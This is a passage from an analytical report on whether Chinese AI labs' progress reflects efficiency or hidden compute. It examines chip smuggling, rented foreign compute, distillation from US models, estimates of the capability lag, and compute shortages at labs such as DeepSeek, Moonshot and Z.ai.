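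The newest Chinese models may be a stronger challenge to the view that compute decides who can compete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., August 2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, it said, nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. If Z.ai and Moonshot achieved this with a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute, Epoch AI was probably too pessimistic about what efficiency can do. If the two companies had obtained many more chips by then, their success would instead support the view that compute is decisive.

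## Smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation

Some claims that Chinese labs are unusually efficient rest on comparing their models' capabilities with outsiders' estimates of how many chips the labs have. If those estimates miss some of the compute, the labs will look more efficient than they are, and compute will wrongly appear to have stopped predicting capability.

A hypothetical US lab has a million chips, and a Chinese lab has 100,000 on record. If both are equally efficient and the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples, the Chinese lab should be about 11 months behind. Its models are only about eight months behind, so an analyst concludes that it is twice as efficient as the US lab. She then learns that it also rents 100,000 chips abroad. It therefore uses a fifth as many chips as the US lab, not a tenth, which predicts a lag of about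 eight months if the two labs are equally efficient.

Hidden compute can also produce a false trend. Suppose unrecorded chips grow from a fifth of a lab's compute to half of it over two years. The lab's apparent efficiency then rises 1.6-fold even if its methods never change. This is especially a problem for tests of whether scarcity leads to innovation, because tighter rules give labs a reason to find chips elsewhere, so the false gain would appear just when the theory predicts a real one.

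Calculating training compute from parameters and tokens avoids this problem but leaves out the compute used for any stronger model whose answers the lab used as training data.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure speed in 8-bit calculations, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute, and the top of the interval would be more than half.

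The estimate combines two methods. One starts with chips that allegedly went missing from legitimate supply chains outside China. Indictments and press investigations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

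Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI lowers the total, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 100,000 detected chips had reached China, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

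The other method counts vendors inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass them. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but they draw on several of the same cases. Most of the seller model's assumptions also come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, or 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though it thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 figure as the starting point for another estimate. The agreement between the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

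| H100-equivalents smuggled (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. These data support the view that smuggling was large, but they cover only one route and so can't establish the total.

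### Rented computing

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. US rules generally allowed them to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres until a November 2026 rule restricted this. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers full of Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s running at 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. That is about three-quarters of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and none of it would appear in a count of chips in China.

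The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article on the institute's research, puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about a million accessed remotely. On that total, smuggled chips would provide about 900,000. A count of only legal imports and domestic chips would come to about 2.7 million, understating China's compute by a factor of 1.7.

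Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, while the institute estimates a fifth. Part of the difference comes from rented chips, which Epoch AI leaves out. Excluding them raises the institute's estimate to about a quarter.

Estimates of rented compute are less settled. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of China's compute. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at a fifth. The later figure comes from a new model, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies were renting less. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's compute, which would also make rented chips more than a third of the total.

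Rented chips probably matter more for training than their share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The totals are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need and got the same figure, but he already knew the first result and admitted that his method involved a lot of guesswork.

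Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. The labs could have obtained Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. The traces don't show how many chips the labs used or whether they broke any rule. Moonshot has been accused of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

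### Distillation as borrowed compute

Distillation originally meant training a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces, so a lab distilling such a model trains on that text instead of the probabilities.

Distillation saves compute because finding a solution takes more work than learning from one. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a hard problem 100 times and succeed once. Its developer has to run all 100 attempts, while a lab that distils the finished model needs only one correct answer. The potential saving has grown as reinforcement learning has taken up more of developers' compute. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that US companies now use more than half their computing resources for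 reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how little of the teacher's compute is counted in the student's. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, about 4 billion tokens in all. Generating that much text took R1 about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on it once takes about 8 × 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as that single pass.

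It would be wrong to add all of R1's training compute to the student's total, since one teacher can serve any number of students. A more useful measure is how much extra compute the student would have needed to do as well without a teacher. The results by model size give some idea of what a student can learn:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
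| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even the largest student, which uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, scores nine points below R1 on GPQA.

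The compute saved by distillation depends just as heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that a lab would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the student models' scores on GPQA without distillation, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. A lab that distils for particular benchmarks can therefore look far more efficient than it is at most other work.

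Epoch AI judges that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which at equal size means a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it probably saved less than sixfold. Epoch AI also notes that people preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller "mini" version only 56% of the time, though the smaller model does considerably worse on some tests.

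The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure using a different method. It calculated that the US advantage in compute should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but they are about six and a half months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two estimates are consistent, because if a 16-fold difference in compute produces a 13-month gap, a fourfold difference produces half that gap.

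But distillation's estimated share is as large as the entire difference between the predicted and actual lag, so better methods would account for none of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes the same six or seven months to everything Chinese labs gain by following US ones, which it calls "drafting". Besides distillation, drafting includes adopting techniques US labs have already proved, buying the same specialised training data and stealing secrets. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) adds the help Chinese researchers get from US models in their daily work. If these other channels matter much, distillation alone is worth less than a fourfold increase in chips.

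### Anthropic's allegations

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. MiniMax alone allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that each might contain about 10,000 tokens, which would make 100 billion in total, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In September it said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It has accused Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges in three months. If those are part of the total, the other developers together accounted for fewer than 50 million. At Lambert's rate, 200 million exchanges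 would come to 2 trillion tokens.

On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation, calling the distillation aggressive and malicious, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). China has rejected the charge. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

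Both sides benefit if people believe them. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, and it argues that these labs stay close through talent, loopholes in the controls and what it calls distillation attacks. Moonshot wants credit for its own research. Its denial also leaves open the possibility that it trained on some of Claude's answers, because a new architecture could still account for most of K3's gains.

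Anthropic can count messages, but it can't see what a lab did with them. Some may have come from programmers using Claude for ordinary work. Researchers have also compared how often models use particular words and phrases, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could learn that from AI-written text on the public internet.

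A lab that relies on distillation also depends on access to its rivals' models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though the effect may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved to close a loophole that exposed their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed both companies. One person said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, which suggests that one company's defences are of limited use while distillers can still use other companies' models.

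### How much apparent efficiency this could explain

Suppose a Chinese lab is exactly as efficient as its US rivals, but an analyst compares its models with its recorded chips and ignores distillation. The table shows how many times as efficient the lab would seem to be.

| Share of the lab's compute that is unrecorded | No distillation | Distillation saves threefold | Distillation saves fivefold |
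|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 42% (the Institute for Progress's national estimate) | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

An ordinary lab with the national average of unrecorded compute could therefore look five to nine times as efficient as its rivals because of hidden chips and distillation. Distillation probably has the larger effect, but its size is also less certain. The national average may not fit any one lab, since Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. Analysts whose compute estimates already include smuggled and rented chips should use the first row, because counting those chips twice would understate a lab's efficiency.

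The first row also applies to the pairs of US and Chinese models with similar scores, whose training compute was calculated from their parameter and token counts. In those pairs, the Chinese models seemed about three times as efficient. Distillation could explain all of that difference if the Chinese labs used it heavily and the US labs didn't. But some of the US models were probably distilled too, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 are little evidence about older models such as Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the efficiency is also certainly real, because DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design saves compute wherever the training text came from.

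A lasting loss of access to US models would make the two explanations easier to separate. A lab that had relied on distillation should fall further behind, while one with better methods of its own should keep its place. But the United States restricted access to rented chips only weeks after Anthropic tightened its defences, so a lab that slows down may be short of chips, answers from US models, or both.

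## The US–China capability gap set against the compute gap

If compute still predicts capability, Chinese models should trail US models by about as many months as the compute gap implies. Researchers disagree about all three quantities needed to check this: the length of the lag, the size of the compute gap, and how fast the leaders' effective compute grows.

### How far behind Chinese models are

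Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has come from a US developer. The best Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. It measures the lag on a given day as the time since the leading US model matched the best Chinese score so far, counting scores within one point as equal. The 14-month figure comes from the start of the series. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

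The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops. A single measurement therefore depends a lot on its timing. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old, so a measurement taken that week would have shown a longer lag than average.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the US lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026.

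### Backward- and forward-looking gaps

The seven-month figure is a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose the best US model scores 160 and US scores rise by 15 points a year, while the best Chinese model scores 154 and Chinese scores rise by 12. US models passed 154 about five months ago, but Chinese models will need six months to reach 160.

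In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the capability gap in two ways. A preliminary ECI calculation gave Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, a score of 155.5, between the scores of two US models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. If the trend in Chinese scores continued, it would reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, with a 90% band of about 9 to 14 months. The second estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates a trend and relies on a Mythos Preview score converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

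The backward-looking gap is the one to compare with compute, because it measures how long ago the leaders had as much effective compute as the follower has today.

### How the benchmark changes the answer

Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. That index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well on. The ECI instead uses the scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. By extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

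K3 looked even stronger on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity. A joint assessment by the US and UK governments put K3 about six months behind US models in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

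Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7%. That figure matches the ratings Heffernan reports from Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. In March 2026 the best US model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. But the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to both would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. If Arena's ratings work like those in chess, a 39-point difference means voters prefer the US model about 56% of the time.

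Percentage-point gaps on ordinary tests have a different flaw: they shrink as models approach a perfect score. If two models stay one unit of log-odds apart, the weaker one scores 27% when the stronger scores 50%, but 87.5% when the stronger scores 95%. The gap falls from 23 points to 7.5 although the weaker model hasn't caught up. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap of 6% in 2026, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Converting either number into months requires knowing how fast the underlying scores were rising.

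Estimates of the gap in months, published in autumn 2026, are closer together. The Hindustan Times gave a range of three to six months in October, and 80,000 Hours gave six and a half. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

### How large the compute gap is

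The compute gap depends on whether one compares training runs, company budgets or whole countries.

Epoch AI tracked the training compute of the ten largest models in and outside China, using data to January 2025. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year for the largest Chinese language models and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level already reached elsewhere, so their runs used about one-eighth as much compute (2.9 squared is 8.4). A different way of fitting the trend puts the gap at about 6.5-fold.

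The ratio of US to Chinese training compute can differ greatly depending on whether it compares the largest runs or the best models. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used 33 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 but used only 4.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max. The compute estimates for all three models are speculative.

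Company budgets give a similar range. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) combined, but those are two small companies. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites reports that Chinese companies as a whole spent about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025. It estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so US companies would have got about 6.4 times as much compute. For 2026, Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections of $764 billion in capital spending by the largest US cloud companies and $102 billion by their Chinese counterparts, a ratio of 7.5.

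80,000 Hours says the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power, which is the most widely repeated national figure. The number comes from the Institute for Progress, and it probably isn't a national total. ChinaTalk, which gives the most specific description of the three, says it compares the top US labs with Chinese labs, including the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Heffernan calls it an advantage in training compute.

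Estimates that cover whole countries are lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at nine to one. Epoch AI estimates, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, that the United States accounted for about 72% of the AI computing power supplied worldwide between 2022 and June 2026 and China for less than 10%, a ratio of more than seven to one. 80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, but that compares production, and China imports and rents much of the compute it uses.

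A national ratio is a poor guide to any one model, because no lab trains with all of its country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. If both divided them in the same way, the ratio between leading labs would match the national ratio. For a national ratio of nine to become 3.5 between leading labs, the leading Chinese lab's share of its country's compute must be about 2.6 times the leading US lab's share. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that a national advantage of about tenfold matters mostly for how many AI "workers" a country can run, and much less for whose best model is better.

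### From a lag in months to a compute ratio

A lab that is L months behind has the effective compute that the leaders had L months ago. If the leaders' training compute grows g-fold a year and their efficiency e-fold, their effective compute has since grown by a factor of (g × e)^(L/12). If the follower now uses equally good methods, the whole difference must come from compute:

compute ratio = (g × e)^(L/12)

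If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their product grows fifteenfold, so a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 15^(7/12), or about five. The table also shows the ratio for faster efficiency growth and for the nine-month lag that follows from ChinaTalk's adjustment for release dates.

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute ratio for a 7-month lag | Compute ratio for a 9-month lag |
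|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 6-fold | 7.3 | 13 |
| 16-fold | 13 | 27 |

The three efficiency rates come from the published estimates compared earlier. A tenfold compute gap corresponds to a seven-month lag if efficiency grows about tenfold a year, and to a nine-month lag if it grows a little over fourfold. So a lab with a tenth of the compute can be seven months behind without any break in the relationship between compute and capability. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the lab should be ten months behind. A seven-month lag would then leave a factor of two unexplained, which distillation or unrecorded chips could easily account for.

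This estimate depends most on the assumption that the follower has the leaders' current methods. If new methods reached Chinese labs as late as the capabilities do, efficiency would drop out of the formula, and a seven-month lag would correspond to only a 2.6-fold gap in compute. A lab with a tenth of the compute would then be 17 months behind. Chinese labs publish much of their own work and read what others publish, so the real situation is probably closer to full sharing than to this delay, although US labs keep some methods secret.

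The formula also assumes that new methods help small and large training runs equally, which Epoch AI acknowledges is an oversimplification. If current methods help larger runs more, as the Transformer did, a tenfold compute gap should produce a longer lag than the formula gives.

The efficiency rate should be the one for leading labs. The 16-fold rate describes labs that are catching up and may already include part of the benefit of distillation, so anyone who uses it shouldn't count that benefit again. However, the threefold rate rests mostly on older data, and frontier scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared. If the leaders' effective compute now grows more than 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a larger compute gap.

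The choice of compute ratio matters just as much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading labs predicts a lag of about five and a half months, slightly shorter than the average on the ECI. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 predicts a lag of about 12 months. (The institute's own figure of 13 months implies slightly slower growth, about 13-fold a year.) If Parrack's ratio is right, compute explains the whole lag and leaves little to attribute to distillation, whereas if the institute's is right, something other than compute has roughly halved the lag.

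The two ratios also fit different views of how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times, which fits the larger ratio. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that text from frontier models is a very efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, which fits the smaller ratio better. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the capability China develops itself from the capability it derives from the United States, but the lag measures only the two combined.

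### Whether the gap should have widened by now

The best argument that compute no longer predicts capability is based on how the US–China capability gap changes over time. If Chinese labs get a shrinking share of the world's chips, they should fall further behind each year. A steady lag would mean that they are making up for lost compute in some other way.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in training runs was growing 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. If those rates had continued, the eightfold gap of January 2025 would have reached about 20-fold by the autumn of 2026. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the predicted lag would have risen from about nine months to 13. To keep it at nine, Chinese labs would have needed to become about 2.4 times as efficient relative to the leaders, or to borrow equivalent gains from them. The US share of new computing power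 also rose, from 60–63% a year in 2022–24 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's account of Epoch AI's data.

But the compute gap between labs may have widened much less. In April 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had hardly changed. It thought this was probably why the capability gap had hardly changed either. Heffernan cites similar growth rates for capital spending, over 80% a year at the large Chinese companies and roughly 76% at their US peers. The AI Futures Project also concludes that the gap is on track to stay the same size, although it thinks Chinese companies would get less compute for their money if the United States narrowed the loopholes in its controls and China made more of its own chips.

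Even a large change in the compute gap would be hard to detect in the capability lag. If the compute ratio doubles, the formula adds only about three months to the lag when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the measured lag has varied between 4 and 14 months. The effect also takes time to appear, because a lab has to install new chips and then train a model on them. If progress at the frontier speeds up, the same compute ratio produces a shorter lag in months. A tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of ten months when the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but only eight when it grows 30-fold.

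The best Chinese model was 2.2 points behind the best US one on the ECI in late July 2025, and 8.7 points behind by December, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5 on scaling01's preliminary estimate. These differences depend on who released a model last, and the uncertainty in each score is a few points, so they show no clear trend.

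Expert estimates haven't moved much either. Recorded Future, a US security company, estimated in 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and the Hindustan Times gave the same range in October 2026.

Several people think the capability gap is growing or about to grow. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that it may be widening. His company competes for chips and investment, which gives him a reason to stress the problem, though telling customers that his models are falling behind is also against his interest. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may be widening because US companies now use AI to develop their next models faster. Ahmed's article raises the possibility of a nine-month lag.

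A steady lag could mean that the compute gap has stayed about the same and compute still predicts capability, or that the gap has widened while Chinese labs became more efficient or borrowed more. Only yearly compute figures for individual labs could show which is right. If the compute ratio between leading labs has doubled since early 2025 and compute predicts capability as before, the average lag should rise from seven months to about ten once models trained on the newer chips are out.

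## Reported compute shortages at Chinese labs since 2025

Chinese labs don't publish yearly totals of their compute, so outsiders have to rely on what lab leaders say about shortages and on how their companies treat customers. The treatment of customers is usually better evidence, because a company loses money by turning away paying customers but not by complaining about a shortage. But most of this evidence concerns the compute a lab uses to answer users' requests, and a lab can run short of that and still have enough for training.

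### What lab leaders have said

At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) has "daily demand" in place of "delivery requirements". Daily demand means answering users, but delivery requirements could also include training models that Alibaba has promised to release.

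Lin's range for the compute gap starts close to most published estimates and extends far above them. His remark is better evidence of how Qwen divided its own compute, which he would know first-hand, than of how much compute US labs had.

At the same summit, Tang Jie of Z.ai said that China's gap with the United States might still be widening. His reason was that US companies keep many of their models private, so the remark is not evidence of a chip shortage. On 27 March, the heads of Z.ai and Moonshot joined Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, and a co-founder of Infinigence on a panel at the Zhongguancun Forum. The panelists warned of a compute shortage, according to Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026).

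*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", and that DeepSeek planned to increase pre-training compute. The company did so four months later with V4-Pro, which took about three times as much training compute as V3. It didn't explain whether a lack of chips, money or time had limited its training compute before.

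Lin also thought that scarcity had made Chinese labs more efficient. Labs with few chips have to design algorithms and infrastructure together, he said, while very rich labs have little incentive to. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that Chinese labs do well with very few chips once someone has shown that an approach works. He thought they were weaker at starting new approaches, which he blamed on China's economy, business environment and culture. If both are right, a shortage may make Chinese labs better at using established methods but not at finding new ones.

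### Prices and rationing

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Sultan and Baptista, *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices*, 2026). V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and 5.6 times as many in total, so its size alone probably doesn't explain a twelvefold price difference. DeepSeek may have set the price high to limit demand.

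It then changed the price twice in just over two months.

| Announced in 2026 | V4-Pro's price per million output tokens | DeepSeek's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 24 yuan (about $3.50) | Limited high-end compute |
| 23 May | 6 yuan, making a temporary discount permanent | None |
| 29 June | 12 yuan at peak hours, 6 yuan otherwise | Better distribution of resources and a more stable service |

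DeepSeek cut its price by three-quarters, which a company that can't meet demand has no obvious reason to do. It had said that it expected the price to fall once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in large quantities, but it did not disclose whether more chips had arrived by May. DeepSeek may instead have cut the price to attract more customers.

DeepSeek's API surcharge applied from 9am to noon and from 2pm to 6pm Beijing time, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). DeepSeek's August price list kept off-peak rates at half the peak rates (DeepSeek, 2026). The company was evidently short of capacity during working hours and had some to spare at other times. But electricity companies also charge more at peak times without any embargo, so the surcharge doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage.

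In April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that a severe shortage had led Chinese developers and cloud providers to restrict their services and raise prices. The details for each company come from a digest that Caixin generated with AI, so they need some caution. In January, Z.ai cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level. It then raised prices in February and March and gave refunds in April. Moonshot and MiniMax had overloaded or suspended services, and Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package. DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March, though software faults can also cause outages.

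Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated version, according to the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

Growing demand caused much of the pressure. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. In April, weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, was seven to eight times its level a year earlier. Even a lab that could buy chips freely might struggle to keep up with that growth.

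### How serving users can crowd out training

A hypothetical Chinese lab has 100,000 chips. It uses 60,000 to serve users and 40,000 for R&D, including training. Demand then rises by half, and the lab can't buy more chips. Serving everyone now takes 90,000 chips, leaving 10,000 for R&D. The lab's total compute hasn't changed, but its R&D compute has fallen by three-quarters. A US rival with a million chips, 400,000 of them for R&D, has gone from ten times the Chinese lab's R&D compute to 40 times.

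Lin described much the same pressure at Qwen. An analyst who compared only the two labs' total compute would see a steady tenfold gap and miss that the Chinese lab had lost most of its R&D compute. If that lab's models fell further behind, she might wrongly conclude that it had become less efficient.

A lab may also restrict users to keep its training on schedule. During the Spring Festival holiday, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential operations to free compute for its AI models, according to Caixin's digest. In November, DeepSeek limited its chatbot, and people familiar with the matter told reporters that it was prioritizing training.

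Saving compute in training can also worsen the shortage of compute for serving users. DeepSeek's engineers acknowledged that V3.2 usually had to generate more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to match the quality of its answers. A lab that makes up for a smaller training run by having the model reason longer needs extra compute every time someone uses the model.

The most direct evidence that shortages have affected research comes from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to the Hindustan Times, they said that research, especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, and that computing shortages were only part of the reason. Late releases are hard to verify because labs rarely publish their schedules.

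### Huawei's Ascend chips

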